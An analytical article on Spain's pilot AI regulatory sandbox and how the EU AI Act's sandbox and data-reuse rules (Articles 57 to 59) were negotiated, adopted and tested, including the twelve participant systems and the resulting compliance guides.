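# Spain's AI sandbox pilot and the regulatory sandbox rules of the EU AI Act

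## The 2021 proposal and the launch of the Spanish pilot, 2021 to 2022

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), which the European Union adopted in 2024, governs the sale and use of AI systems in the Union. It requires every member state to have an AI regulatory sandbox, a framework in which a company or public body can develop and test an innovative AI system for a limited time under a public authority's supervision. In June 2022, while the act was still a draft, the Spanish government and the European Commission launched a pilot sandbox to try out the draft's requirements on real AI systems. Spain then chaired the Council of the EU in the second half of 2023, when negotiators settled the final text. Judging whether the pilot shaped the sandbox rules requires knowing what the draft already contained before the pilot began, and what Spain and the Commission said the pilot would deliver.

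### The draft law and who decides on it

The Commission, the EU's executive, presented the draft on 21 April 2021. The European Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council, made up of ministers from the national governments, then had to decide on it. They decide "on an equal footing", as the Parliament noted in its summary of the proposal, so neither can pass the law alone. Each first settles its own position, and negotiators for both then meet the Commission in talks called a trilogue to agree on one text. The Council's chair, or presidency, passes to a different member state every six months, and the government holding it negotiates for the others.

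The European Commission's draft, *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021), sought to regulate uses of AI according to how dangerous they were. Article 1 combined bans on certain practices with requirements for high-risk AI systems and transparency duties for some others, such as systems that interact with people. The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) distinguished four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal.

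Most of the draft's obligations applied to high-risk systems. A system was high-risk if it served one of the listed sensitive uses, in fields such as education, employment, essential services, law enforcement or border management. Software that ranks job applicants is a typical example. A system was also high-risk if it was a safety component of a product that other EU legislation already regulated. The obligations fell mainly on the provider, the company or body that develops the system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name.

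*Proposals for the AI regulatory sandbox in Spain*, an analysis written in spring 2023, describes what the provider would have to do. It would have to identify the system's risks and reduce them to an acceptable level, control the quality of its training data, and document the design. The system would have to record events automatically and allow human supervisors to intervene. Before selling it, the provider would put it through a conformity assessment, which establishes whether a high-risk system meets the requirements. For products, an outside body would usually do this under the existing product rules, while for most other high-risk systems the provider would do it itself. After the sale, the provider would have to monitor the system and report serious incidents.

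Many of these duties are hard to translate into engineering work. The draft did not specify, for example, how hard a provider had to look for "foreseeable" risks. In a sandbox, a provider could work out such questions with a regulator before its product reached the market.

### Draft Articles 53 to 55

Regulatory sandboxes began in British financial regulation. Marcelin's *AI regulatory sandboxes* dates their start to 2016, while Genicot's *From Blueprint to Reality* (2024) dates it to 2015. In a sandbox, a company usually tests a new product under a regulator's guidance, and the regulator often relaxes some of the rules, typically through an individual exemption.

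The Commission adopted the first half of that arrangement but not the second. In the presentation *Regulatory sandboxes in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, Ivanova (2021), a Commission legal officer, cited the success of sandboxes in finance, energy and data protection as the inspiration, but stated that the AI Act's version would allow no derogation from the AI requirements. Participants would get advice instead. When the Commission explained the articles to the member states' working party that October, in *Artificial Intelligence Act* (European Commission, 2021), it added that regulators would have a margin of discretion in applying the requirements to a particular project. This would let regulators interpret the rules flexibly, but not exempt participants from them.

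The 2021 draft did not require any member state to open a sandbox. Draft Article 53 covered sandboxes "established by one or more Member States competent authorities" (the national bodies that would supervise the act) or by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions. It set out what a sandbox must provide if an authority chose to create one. The law firm Garrigues described the original provision as a recommendation that later amendments turned into a requirement, now in Article 57.

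A project under draft Article 53 would have followed a specific plan and ended before the system went on sale. The draft allowed testing in real conditions if the environment stayed controlled. If a test revealed a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the participant had to reduce the risk immediately or stop testing. One project could cover data protection law and sector rules as well as the AI Act, with the relevant regulators involved. Authorities would report every year to the Commission and a European board of national representatives, including lessons learnt and recommendations. Implementing acts, which are detailed binding rules that the Commission adopts later, would set the practical conditions, such as who could apply, how selection would work and how a project would end.

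The sandbox rules offered little protection to a start-up deciding whether to open its system to a regulator. Participants stayed liable for any damage under ordinary liability laws. Supervisors could still correct and punish them, although, as Ivanova explained, an authority deciding on a data protection fine would have to consider the participant's conduct in the sandbox.

Draft Article 54 was the one place where the draft did loosen something. EU data protection law restricts further processing, the use of personal data for a purpose other than the one for which someone collected them. The article created a legal basis for such reuse inside a sandbox, for AI systems that served the public interest in at least one of three areas:

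- the prevention, investigation and prosecution of crime, under the control of the competent authorities;
- public safety and public health, including the prevention and treatment of disease;
- protection of the environment.

The conditions were strict. The developer had to need the data to meet one of the act's requirements and be unable to meet it effectively with synthetic or non-personal data. The processing could not lead to any measure or decision affecting the people the data described. The proposal also required monitoring for high risks to fundamental rights and set specific rules on storage, access, security and documentation. A hospital developing a diagnostic system might have qualified, but a retailer improving its product recommendations would not have.

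Under draft Article 55, member states were to give small companies priority access to sandboxes, run awareness campaigns for them and open a dedicated channel for their questions. Smaller companies were also to pay lower conformity assessment fees, in proportion to their size.

By the autumn of 2021, more than eight months before the launch in Brussels, the draft already included the project plan, the direct supervision, the annual reports, the data reuse, the priority for small firms and the Commission's power to write common rules. The pilot cannot have been the origin of any of these. It had more room to influence the points still in dispute, which were being debated without any evidence from Spain. *Artificial intelligence act and regulatory sandboxes* (Madiega and Van De Pol, 2022), a summary from the European Parliament's research service published six days before the launch, recorded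 three complaints from academics and interested parties: the draft gave participants no protection from liability, it left too much variation between countries, and its fit with data protection law was unclear. A draft report in Parliament that April had also called for more transparency about how authorities ran and used sandboxes.

### The launch in Brussels

The launch event, titled "Bringing the AI Regulation Forward", took place on 27 June 2022 at the Commission's headquarters. Thierry Breton, the European Commissioner for the Internal Market, and Nadia Calviño, Spain's first vice-president and economy minister, opened it by video. According to CEN-CENELEC, the two European standards organisations that work together on AI, one panel discussed how sandboxes might relieve the pressure on small and medium-sized companies. Its speakers were Dragoş Tudorache, a member of the European Parliament;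 Daniel Všetečka of the Czech industry ministry; Sebastian Toffaletti of the European DIGITAL SME Alliance; and Cinzia Missiroli, CEN-CENELEC's director for standardisation and digital solutions.

Spain took on most of the work and paid for the pilot. Its government had initiated the project, and the State Secretariat for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence, part of Calviño's ministry, was in charge, according to the trade outlet ESMARTCITY (2022). The European Commission's *First regulatory sandbox on Artificial Intelligence presented* (2022) put the budget at about 4.3 million euros over roughly three years, from the EU recovery funds assigned to Spain after the pandemic. The money came through Spain's national AI strategy and made up less than one percent of the strategy's total of about 500 million euros.

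The Commission committed to less. It co-organised the event and offered its existing Expert Group on AI and Digitalisation of Businesses as a forum where other member states could cooperate on the pilot. Those states could follow the pilot or join it, and the Commission spoke of a possible "pan-European AI regulatory sandbox". On the day of the launch, it also promised in *Watch the launch of Spanish AI Sandbox* to circulate a full concept paper after the discussions. It announced no money beyond the recovery funds and did not commit to revising its proposal based on the results.

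The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, had no formal role in the pilot, but they looked forward to seeing its results feed into their standards. European standards spell out in technical detail how a product can satisfy a legal requirement, and the two organisations' joint committee, JTC 21, was already working on AI. Missiroli spoke about how experience from sandboxes could inform those standards, and how the standards could then spread the lessons to companies that had never taken part. CEN-CENELEC mentioned no procedure for incorporating the results.

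### Why Spain volunteered

The Spanish government justified the pilot mostly by its benefits for Europe. The *AI regulatory and ethical framework* in its digital agenda, España Digital, argued that a common framework for AI would protect fundamental rights, make member states more competitive and support Europe's "digital sovereignty". The sandbox would bring authorities and developers together to define good practice for applying the future law.

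The 2023 analysis *Proposals for the AI regulatory sandbox in Spain* reports that the Spanish authorities saw the pilot as an excellent opportunity to promote the country's AI sector. It attributes the choice of Spain mainly to the authorities' own initiative, noting that no other country had committed so firmly to investing in the idea or had yet created an agency to supervise the act. Spain had provided for its agency, the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence (AESIA), in the 2022 budget, but the agency had not yet started work in A Coruña.

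The same analysis offers two further explanations for why the Commission accepted the offer, both plausible but more speculative. Spain had recently run a sandbox for financial technology, whose first call drew 67 projects, so its officials had some experience. Calviño had also worked at the Commission from 2006 to 2018, rising to director-general, which may have helped the Commission to trust the plan.

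The analysis also claims that the sandbox had secured Spain "a privileged position to influence the definition and execution of the legislative text". This claim dates from before the pilot had tested any systems, and it is an expectation of influence rather than evidence that the influence occurred.

### A sandbox with no rules to relax

The Commission called the pilot the first regulatory sandbox on AI. That is true within the EU if it means a sandbox for the AI Act, but Marcelin notes that the United Kingdom and Norway already had sandboxes for AI products. The Spanish pilot was unusual because the AI Act was not in force in 2022, so providers had no obligations under it to be exempted from. A British fintech company, by contrast, might enter a sandbox because the regulator could suspend a rule that stood in its way.

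In the pilot, providers would try to meet requirements that did not yet bind them while officials watched and advised, and both sides would record what worked. The European Commission listed three things to test: the requirements themselves, conformity assessment and the activities that follow a sale. Genicot observes that some sandboxes are essentially forums for discussion between regulators and developers, while others exist mainly to grant exemptions. The Spanish design is of the first kind. A company had reason to join if it wanted early advice and a head start on its competitors, but not if it hoped to do something otherwise illegal.

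This design also limited what lawmakers could learn about sandboxes from the pilot. Draft Article 54 had no legal force, so it could not authorise anyone in Spain to reuse personal data, and existing data protection law still applied in full. The pilot also could not show whether the draft protected participants enough from AI Act fines, because no authority could yet impose them. It was much better suited to finding out whether a small company could understand the high-risk requirements and what meeting them would involve. Those findings would bear on the obligations for high-risk systems and the guidance about them, but only indirectly on how the law should organise sandboxes. Spanish officials would still learn something from running a sandbox about selecting and supervising participants.

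Parliament and the Council were still amending the 2021 draft, so participants also risked adapting their systems to requirements that would be different in the final law.

### What Spain and the Commission promised, and for when

The commitments made at the launch were fairly specific:

| Promise | Date given in June 2022 |
|---|---|
| Full concept paper for the sandbox | After the launch event |
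| Start of the tests | From October 2022 |
| Publication of the results | Second half of 2023, during Spain's Council presidency |
| Guidelines for providers on implementing the obligations, with good practices and lessons learnt | No separate date; the form in which the pilot's experience was to appear |
| Methods of control and follow-up for national supervisory authorities | No separate date |
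| Duration of the pilot's budget | About three years |

The European Commission said the guidelines would pass on the experience from the sandbox to the member states, so they too were probably due in the second half of 2023. AESIA published guides in December 2025. The guidelines were meant to be easy to follow and useful above all to small companies. The timetable was ambitious, because the programme had three years of funding but was to publish its results after little more than a year of tests at most.

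The accounts differ on how the pilot's results would be used. According to the Commission's English notice, other governments and the Commission itself might use them to prepare the implementation of the future regulation. ESMARTCITY, whose article otherwise follows the notice closely, wrote that they might help prepare the regulation itself, which would give the pilot a role in writing the law rather than only in helping people apply it. The Spanish wording may just be a loose paraphrase, and the rest of the Commission's notice supports the narrower reading because it emphasizes guidelines and readiness within two years.

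The timing also supports this. The Council adopted its position on the act in December 2022, two months after the tests were due to begin. Even if the pilot had run exactly to schedule, it would have had almost no findings to offer by then, and its published results could have reached the negotiators only during the trilogue of late 2023.

The pilot fell behind schedule. According to *Proposals for the AI regulatory sandbox in Spain*, from the second half of 2022 Spanish officials were preparing for the pilot by drafting guidelines and a national legal framework, but had yet to decide how to select companies, how to protect their data and how other countries could take part. No tests took place in October 2022, and in April 2023 the government was still finalising the legal act that would formally open the sandbox.

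## The Spanish Council presidency and Articles 57 to 59, 2023 to 2024

The Council and the European Parliament settled their positions on the sandbox rules while Spanish officials were still preparing the pilot. The Council agreed its position unanimously on 6 December 2022, and Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023. Spain took over the Council presidency on 1 July and had to defend a position that the governments had adopted before the pilot had tested anything, against a Parliament that wanted to go considerably further.

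### The two positions

The most detailed record of the negotiations is a series of notes, all bearing the law's title, that the Spanish presidency sent to the other governments before the trilogues. The earliest, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), dates from 10 July. The Council of the EU's note of 25 September has a table comparing the Commission's draft of the sandbox articles, the positions of Parliament and the Council, and the provisional agreement.

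The main dispute was whether sandboxes should be compulsory. The Council wanted to let national authorities choose whether to open one, as in the 2021 draft. Parliament wanted every member state to have one running by the day the act began to apply. The EU AI Act Newsletter, relying on the journalist Luca Bertuzzi, reported that eight governments supported the voluntary version in July 2023 and some others preferred Parliament's.

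Parliament and the Council also disagreed about what a company should gain by taking part. Parliament offered a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities would presume a system compliant if it met the requirements when it left the sandbox. The Council offered a written proof and an exit report, which authorities could take into account later. Both would spare a participant from fines if it kept to its plan and followed the regulator's guidance in good faith, but Parliament's protection covered only the AI Act, while the Council's covered any EU or national law that applied to the system.

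| Issue | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| National sandbox | Optional | Compulsory | Compulsory, but a state may join an existing sandbox |
| Benefit on leaving | Written proof and exit report | Presumption of conformity | The Council's two documents, with more weight |
| Protection from fines | AI Act and other laws | AI Act only | AI Act, and other laws if their regulators took part |
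| Stopping a project | Authorities use their discretion flexibly | Power to suspend for a time or for good | Parliament's power, with discretion from the Council's text |
| Fields for data reuse | Adds energy, transport, public services and cybersecurity | Adds transport safety and critical infrastructure, drops crime | A merged list, with crime under a separate rule |
| Real-world tests outside a sandbox | Allowed | No provision | Allowed, with extra safeguards |
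| Common rules | Implementing acts | A delegated act within 12 months | Implementing acts, with much of Parliament's content |

The origin labels on some passages in the September table are not very reliable. For example, one condition on data reuse is attributed to the Council, although it reads the same in all three texts. Comparing the wording is more reliable and shows a fairly even split. Parliament won the duty to have a sandbox and most of the detailed guarantees for participants, while the Council won the exit documents, real-world testing and a longer list of fields for data reuse.

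### Spain in the chair

Spain put the sandbox articles near the front of the queue. It held an all-day meeting of national officials on 5 July, and five days later the Council of the EU's note asked the governments how far they could move:

- They could accept a compulsory sandbox, if states could share one or join one at Union level.
- They could accept the presumption of conformity, if providers had to include the exit report in the declaration of conformity, the formal statement that a system meets the law.
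- They could offer Parliament stricter safeguards in return for real-world testing outside sandboxes.

The presidency also raised the idea of bringing notified bodies, the outside organisations that assess some high-risk products, into the sandbox to carry out the assessment there. According to The EU AI Act Newsletter, the presidency worried that a presumption of conformity would mean losing control over the compliance process.

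The Council of the EU (2023) recorded that the member states' ambassadors prepared a revised negotiating mandate on 14 July. At the second trilogue, on 18 July, the negotiators reached a compromise on most of the chapter on innovation. They then turned it into legal text in technical meetings, and by 25 September the sandbox articles were provisionally agreed, with a few phrases still in brackets. Agence Europe's *AI Act, European Parliament and EU Council negotiators close in on agreement* reported the same progress after Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, briefed a committee on 19 September. At the third trilogue, on 2 and 3 October, the negotiators endorsed further parts of the act that were not in serious dispute. The sandbox rules were therefore largely settled two months before the political agreement.

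The rules on testing outside sandboxes took longer to agree. In a Council of the EU note of 17 October, the presidency proposed that a market surveillance authority, which checks products already on sale, must approve each test. If the authority had not answered within 45 days, the provider could go ahead. The proposal also limited tests to six months, with one possible extension of the same length, and gave people the right to have their data deleted. The issue was still open on 24 November, when another Council note listed it among twelve topics for the fifth trilogue.

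That trilogue began on 6 December. The day before, Table.Media's *Trilogue on the AI Act* (2023) quoted Carme Artigas, Spain's Secretary of State for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence, as being "very hopeful". The negotiators reached a political agreement later that week. The rules on testing outside sandboxes became Article 60.

### Whether the pilot shaped the articles

No company had entered the pilot by then, so it had produced no test results. *Spain*, a notice the law firm Linklaters wrote before the deal, reported that pre-registration had just opened. Spain adopted Royal Decree 817/2023, which governs the pilot, only in November, after the negotiators had agreed on most of the sandbox text. According to Marcelin, the sandbox itself opened in 2025.

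This leaves the design work and Spain's position as chair. The best argument for some influence is that the same people were involved in both. Artigas's department ran the pilot, and she also spoke for the Council on the act. Her officials had spent about a year designing the pilot, and that work probably affected how they judged proposals such as the presumption of conformity. An effect is most likely in details that neither side had brought to the negotiations, such as the option of meeting the national duty through an existing sandbox. Spain's July note had suggested something similar, though only for sandboxes at Union level.

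Most of the other elements have a documented source elsewhere. The compulsory sandbox came from Parliament, which had voted for it before Spain's presidency began. Statewatch's *EU Artificial Intelligence Act consolidated version of the Presidency’s compromise text* shows that a Council draft from June 2022, the month of the pilot's launch, already allowed live testing in sandboxes. That draft also added a benefit for participants in a paragraph 4a. In the Council's final position, paragraph 4a contained the written proof and exit report, so the idea for these probably also predates the pilot's design work.

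The presidency's four covering notes do not mention the pilot and justify each proposal by the need to reach agreement with Parliament. This is only modest evidence that the pilot did not influence the proposals, because a presidency writes such notes to secure a mandate and has little reason to explain where an idea came from.

The Spanish Government's *Government successfully concludes Europe's first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026) credits the country's presidency with having "decisively pushed" for the adoption of the act, but it presents the sandbox as a separate achievement, not as the source of any article. Linklaters, writing during the negotiations, expected the pilot's report to help shape EU-wide guidelines, which is also a claim about how the law would be applied. Spain's influence as chair is well documented, but the case for the pilot's influence on these articles rests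 on an overlap of people and dates.

### Article 57: how a sandbox works

The act became law in 2024. In the final text, draft Article 53 became Articles 57 and 58, and draft Article 54 became Article 59. *Article 57* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives both the original wording and later amendments, and this account follows the original.

The act required every member state to ensure that its competent authorities had at least one national sandbox operational by 2 August 2026, a deadline the EU later postponed. States could add regional or local sandboxes, and the European Data Protection Supervisor could open one for EU institutions. The act does not settle which national authority should be in charge. Genicot argues that market surveillance authorities are the natural choice, because advising providers on compliance is close to their ordinary work.

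A state could also meet its duty by setting up a sandbox with other states or joining an existing one that gave it an "equivalent level of national coverage". Longo, Bagni and Seferi (2025), in *Unboxing the complexity of the AI regulatory sandboxes’ ecosystem*, favour joint sandboxes because small authorities could pool scarce experts and companies would be less able to shop around for the most lenient regulator. They also point out that there are few examples to copy and that the partners would need a fair way to divide places, perhaps in proportion to the applications from each country.

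The provider and the authority first agree on a sandbox plan, which sets out the project's objectives, conditions, timeframe, methodology and requirements. As in the 2021 draft, the project ends before the system goes on sale and may include supervised tests in real-world conditions.

Participants must still reduce any significant risk that appears during the project. If no effective mitigation is possible, the authority can temporarily or permanently suspend the tests or the company's participation. It must then inform the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the act at Union level. The act also confirms the authorities' discretion, which the Commission described in 2021, and requires them to use it to support innovation.

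At the end of a provider's time in the sandbox, the authority writes an exit report on the activities, results and lessons learnt. If the provider asks, the authority also supplies written proof of the activities successfully completed. The provider can use both documents in its conformity assessment. Market surveillance authorities and notified bodies must take them "positively into account" and speed up the assessment "to a reasonable extent". This duty is much weaker than Parliament's presumption of conformity, since an authority can still find that the system breaks the rules. It may also matter less for the many providers that assess their own systems, because they have no outside assessor to speed up. For them, the documents would be more useful if a regulator questioned the system later.

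The Commission and the AI Board, the body of member state representatives that advises on the act, can read an exit report only if the provider agrees. The report can be published only if both the provider and the authority agree. The act keeps the annual reports from the 2021 draft, but authorities must now publish them or summaries of them, and include incidents and any recommendations for revising the act. This gives sandboxes a formal way to influence future law, which the Spanish pilot did not have in 2023.

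Participants remain liable for damage, as in the draft, but they face no administrative fines under the AI Act if they observe the plan and the terms of participation and follow the authority's guidance in good faith. The same protection applies to fines under another law if the authority responsible for that law actively supervised the system and gave guidance on compliance.

Genicot has two doubts about this protection. Most of the act's requirements, and the fines for breaching them, apply only once a system is on the market or in use. Sandbox projects take place before then, so the protection may spare participants few fines. He also questions whether the AI Act can limit the powers that regulators hold under other laws, and suggests that legislators would have to amend those laws to make the exemption secure. He considers real-world testing closer to a true regulatory exemption, because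 it does not count as putting a system on the market and so avoids most of the high-risk requirements.

### Article 58: the rules left to the Commission

As in the draft, the act has the Commission set the practical conditions in implementing acts. The European Commission's *Article 58* states that the aim is to avoid different systems across the Union. A committee of national representatives votes on implementing acts, so governments kept more control than they would have had under the delegated act Parliament wanted.

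The implementing acts must lay down common principles on the criteria for eligibility and selection, the procedures from application to exit, and the terms for participants. Article 58 already fixes much of their content. Sandboxes must be open to any provider that meets transparent and fair criteria, and applicants must receive a decision within three months. Small and medium-sized companies take part free of charge, apart from exceptional costs. Providers can apply together with the organisations that will use their systems. The length of a project must suit its complexity and scale, and the authority can extend it.

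Two of the instructions are in tension. National authorities should have as much flexibility as possible in running their sandboxes, as the Council had wanted. Procedures should also be streamlined across the Union, and participation in one country must have the same legal effects everywhere, as Parliament had proposed. The more freely each authority designs its sandbox, the harder it is for another country to rely on its exit reports.

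Parliament had wanted the Commission to act within 12 months of the law's entry into force. The adopted article contains no deadline, so it did not require the Commission to finish before the member states' deadline of August 2026.

### Article 59: reusing personal data

EU data protection law restricts the use of personal data for purposes other than the one it was collected for, so a hospital that recorded blood tests to treat patients cannot simply give them to a team building software. Article 59 permits such reuse in a sandbox, solely to develop, train and test certain AI systems, if the project meets ten conditions.

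The first condition restricts the purpose. The system must safeguard a substantial public interest in at least one listed field. Two fields remain from the 2021 draft: public safety and health, now including disease detection, and the environment, now including biodiversity and climate measures. The act adds three more:

- energy sustainability;
- the safety and resilience of transport, critical infrastructure and networks;
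- the efficiency and quality of public administration and public services.

The Council of the EU's September table shows that disease detection and biodiversity were added to this list by Parliament, and energy and public services by the Council. The Council's text also made clear that private companies could qualify as well as public bodies.

Suppose a regional health service wants to build software that finds early signs of kidney disease in routine blood tests. It has ten years of patient records, which its doctors collected for treatment. The software is high-risk because it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment.

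| Condition | The kidney disease project |
|---|---|
| (a) A substantial public interest in a listed field | Detecting disease is part of public health |
| (b) The data are necessary to meet a high-risk requirement, and anonymised, synthetic or other non-personal data would not be effective | The act requires suitable training data, and the service shows that synthetic records leave out rare combinations of illnesses |
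| (c) Monitoring for high risks to the people concerned, and a way to stop | Staff check whether anyone could identify patients from the results, and can halt the work |
| (d) A separate, protected environment with restricted access | The records sit on an isolated server that only authorised staff can enter |
| (e) Sharing of the original data only as data protection law allows, and none of personal data created in the sandbox | Patient-level predictions stay in the sandbox |
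| (f) No measures or decisions affecting the people concerned, and no effect on their data rights | Doctors do not use the predictions to treat these patients |
| (g) Security measures, and deletion at the end | The service encrypts its copies and deletes them when the project closes |
| (h) Logs of the processing for as long as the project lasts | The server records each use of the data |
| (i) A full description of training and testing, with the results | The service adds it to the technical documentation |
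| (j) A short public summary | The authority publishes the aims and expected results on its website |

The project would qualify, but two of the conditions are stricter than they first appear. Condition (b) ties the reuse of data to the requirements for high-risk systems, so a system that does not have to meet those requirements seems to fall outside the article. On a literal reading of condition (f), the health service could not rely on Article 59 to call in a patient for an examination if the software flagged untreated kidney disease, because that would be a decision affecting the patient. The service would need other legal grounds.

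An insurer might want to reuse its customers' medical claims to train a system that sets life insurance premiums. The system is high-risk, and the insurer might well need real data to make it accurate. But even if the insurer used an isolated server, kept full logs and deleted everything afterwards, the project would fail condition (a), because insurance pricing is not in any of the listed fields.

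Data reuse for police work has a separate rule. Parliament had removed crime from the permitted fields, while the Council wanted to allow such reuse where a specific EU or national law provided a basis. The adopted article follows the Council and applies the same ten conditions to police projects.

Article 59 also leaves other data protection rules in place. If a law allows certain records to be used only for the purposes it names, a sandbox project cannot use them for anything else. A project that fails the ten conditions may still go ahead if it has another valid legal basis. The insurer could, for example, ask its customers for consent.

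## The pilot in operation and what it produced, 2023 to 2026

The Spanish pilot ran under a national regulation, Royal Decree 817/2023 of 8 November 2023, rather than under Articles 57 to 59 of the EU AI Act. Spain's official gazette, the BOE, published it as *Real Decreto 817/2023, de 8 de noviembre* (2023). The first companies entered the pilot 17 months after the decree.

### Royal Decree 817/2023

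The act had no final text in November 2023, so the decree based the pilot on a draft, the Council's position of late 2022, and copied its list of high-risk uses into an annex. Participants were to meet the Council's version of the requirements on risk management, data quality, technical documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. If the negotiators changed the draft in important ways, the State Secretariat for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence, which ran the pilot, would update its instructions. Because of the delay, the act was final before any company started work, which removed most of the difficulty of testing against a draft.

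The pilot was open to companies and public bodies resident in Spain or with a permanent establishment there. Others could join through a consortium with a Spanish-based representative. Providers could propose high-risk systems, general-purpose systems or foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks). An organisation that used a system could take part together with its provider. Each provider could enter only one system, which had to be mature enough to go on sale or into service by the end of the pilot. The decree excluded military systems and practices that the draft act would ban, such as social scoring.

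Officials were to score each application on criteria such as innovation, social or business impact, explainability, maturity and the quality of its technical report. They also had to seek a varied mix of high-risk uses and give credit to start-ups and small companies. These criteria make sense for a project meant to produce guidance, but they favour companies that already document their systems well. Those companies will probably find the act easier to follow than most.

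Participants received no payment. They gained training, individual advice and two documents at the end, but much less legal benefit than Article 57 later offered:

| Issue | Spanish pilot | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement at the start | Implementation plan | Sandbox plan |
| Documents at the end | Certificate of participation and an assessment of the results | Written proof and exit report |
| Effect outside the sandbox | None for the self-assessment of compliance | Other authorities must take the documents into account |
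| Fines | No protection | Protection for participants who follow the plan and guidance in good faith |
| Personal data | Existing data protection law applies in full | Article 59 permits some further processing |

The lack of protection from fines mattered mainly for data protection, where participants could already be fined. Spain's data protection agency took part in the pilot, but the decree did not limit its power to punish a participant that had followed its advice.

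The two documents at the end closely resemble the written proof and exit report in the Council's earlier position, so if one text was based on the other, Spain's was probably based on the Council's.

### From 44 applications to 12 systems

The government opened the formal call in December 2024, more than a year after pre-registration. The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital (2024), Spain's digital ministry, set a deadline of 23 January 2025. The call closed a week later than that, with 44 applications.

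The State Secretariat published a provisional selection on 3 April and confirmed it on 24 April. The final decision, the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *Resolución de la Secretaria de Estado de Digitalización e Inteligencia Artificial* (2025), includes the scores. Officials took the two best qualifying applications in each sector, which produced 11 systems because machinery had only one. They added a twelfth, from Made of Genes, because a separate EU law covers in vitro diagnostics, meaning tests on samples such as blood. The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *El Gobierno pone en marcha el primer entorno de pruebas* (2025) describes what each system does:

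| Sector | Participant | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential services | Dedomena | Rates people's credit risk from their bank transactions | 77.00 |
| Essential services | A Galician research foundation, FCITICG | Processes transcripts of emergency communications at Galicia's 112 centre | 65.45 |
| Biometrics | Veridas | Checks buyers' ages at vending machines | 78.85 |
| Biometrics | Herta Security | Recognises faces in crowds | 72.13 |
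| Employment | Adevinta Jobs | Ranks applicants on the job site InfoJobs | 77.08 |
| Employment | Shakers | Matches freelancers with projects | 53.98 |
| Critical infrastructure | Imotion Analytics | Detects incidents in vehicles, crowds and transport sites | 81.50 |
| Critical infrastructure | Loradix Red | Protects data flows in the remote management of electricity distribution | 71.08 |
| Machinery | Airbus Operations | Answers operators' questions about work instructions, using Google's Gemini | 63.33 |
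| Medical devices | Tucuvi Care | Monitors patients through automated phone calls | 69.60 |
| Medical devices | Bit&Brain Technologies | Helps treat and prevent sleep problems, using data from wearable devices | 68.20 |
| In vitro diagnostics | Made of Genes | Estimates the risk of metabolic diseases such as diabetes | 60.45 |

The limit of two systems per sector made the pilot more varied but somewhat lowered its quality. The Galician health service's tool for searching medical histories scored 67.465 but was left out because two other medical systems had scored higher. Shakers got in with 53.98 because there was less competition in employment.

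The resolution lists 29 rejected applications. Eight had qualified but were not among the best two in their sector, and 11 fell short on innovation, impact or total score. One was a second system from Herta, rejected because of the limit of one per provider. The remaining nine had not shown that their system was high-risk. The other three of the 44 applications probably dropped out at an earlier check. After that check, Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *Resolución de la Secretaría de Estado de Digitalización e Inteligencia Artificial* (2025) announced which applications had been admitted and which counted as withdrawn. Two rejected applicants, Ubikare and Findspo, objected to the provisional result. The State Secretariat dismissed both objections without giving its reasons in the resolution.

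Nine applicants, more than a fifth of those listed, failed on classification because they could not show that they belonged to the category the call was for. Some may have written poor applications, but the result suggests that many companies will struggle even to work out whether the strictest requirements apply to them.

The resolution does not explain why one of the admitted systems, an Airbus assistant that answers questions about a document, counts as high-risk under machinery law. A published explanation would have helped other companies with similar tools.

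### Training, adaptation and verification

The participants began in April 2025. According to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital, the AI Office joined the State Secretariat for the first meeting. The project then had three phases: training and advice on the obligations, analysis and adaptation of the systems, and a final phase on compliance. The ministry published two versions of its closing press release, *El Gobierno concluye con éxito el primer Sandbox de inteligencia artificial* (2026). One describes the final phase as "verification" of compliance, and the other describes it as "support" for compliance.

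The decree helps to explain what this phase involved. Each company assessed its own system, and officials then examined the documents. The ministry's releases do not follow any single system through the pilot, but the decree shows what Adevinta, for example, would have had to do with its ranking of job applicants:

1. Adevinta would agree an implementation plan with the State Secretariat, setting out which requirements it would address. It would receive draft guides and could put questions to officials and expert advisers.
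2. It would adapt the ranking to the requirements. This could mean checking the quality of the CVs and job offers used for training, logging how the system produced each ranking, and making sure a recruiter could supervise the results. It would also report on how the changes had affected the gender gap, an obvious concern in recruitment.
3. It would assess whether the system, its technical documentation, its quality management and its plan for monitoring after sale met the requirements, and submit the evidence. If officials were satisfied, Adevinta would present and defend its assessment in front of them. If they were not, it would have three months to correct the problems before they ended its participation.

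Participants were also to meet about once a month to compare experiences. The Spanish AI supervisor AESIA, the data protection agency, the Bank of Spain and the aviation safety agency were all involved, which gave companies access to several regulators at once. The last two fit a group that included a credit-scoring company and an aircraft manufacturer.

The pilot closed in Madrid on 12 June 2026, when María González Veracruz, the Secretary of State for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence, gave diplomas to the teams behind 11 systems. The ministry did not name the twelfth system or explain why it had not finished. Under the decree, a company could withdraw for a justified reason, and officials could remove it for failing the compliance check, withholding information or committing too few resources. If the company could not meet the requirements even with free expert help, that would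 be important evidence about the act, much more so than if it had left because its product plans changed.

### The 16 guides

The ministry announced the pilot's main product, a set of guides for companies, on 11 December 2025, while the participating companies were still taking part. The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *El Gobierno facilita a las empresas guías de apoyo* (2025) states that the guides contain the pilot's conclusions. Spain had promised them for the second half of 2023, so they were about two years late. The act had been law for more than a year by then, but the guides could still help companies because the high-risk requirements did not yet apply.

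Under the decree, participants received preliminary guides, tried to apply them and reported what should change. Unpaid outside experts appointed by the State Secretariat also reviewed the drafts. One was Óscar Lage, a cybersecurity director at the research centre TECNALIA. TECNALIA's *Our colleague, Óscar Lage will participate in Spain's first AI Sandbox* (2025) states that his work would include improving the guides and helping to answer participants' questions. The notice dates from 28 November, less than two weeks before the guides came out, so if Lage started around then, he can have had little effect on the first edition.

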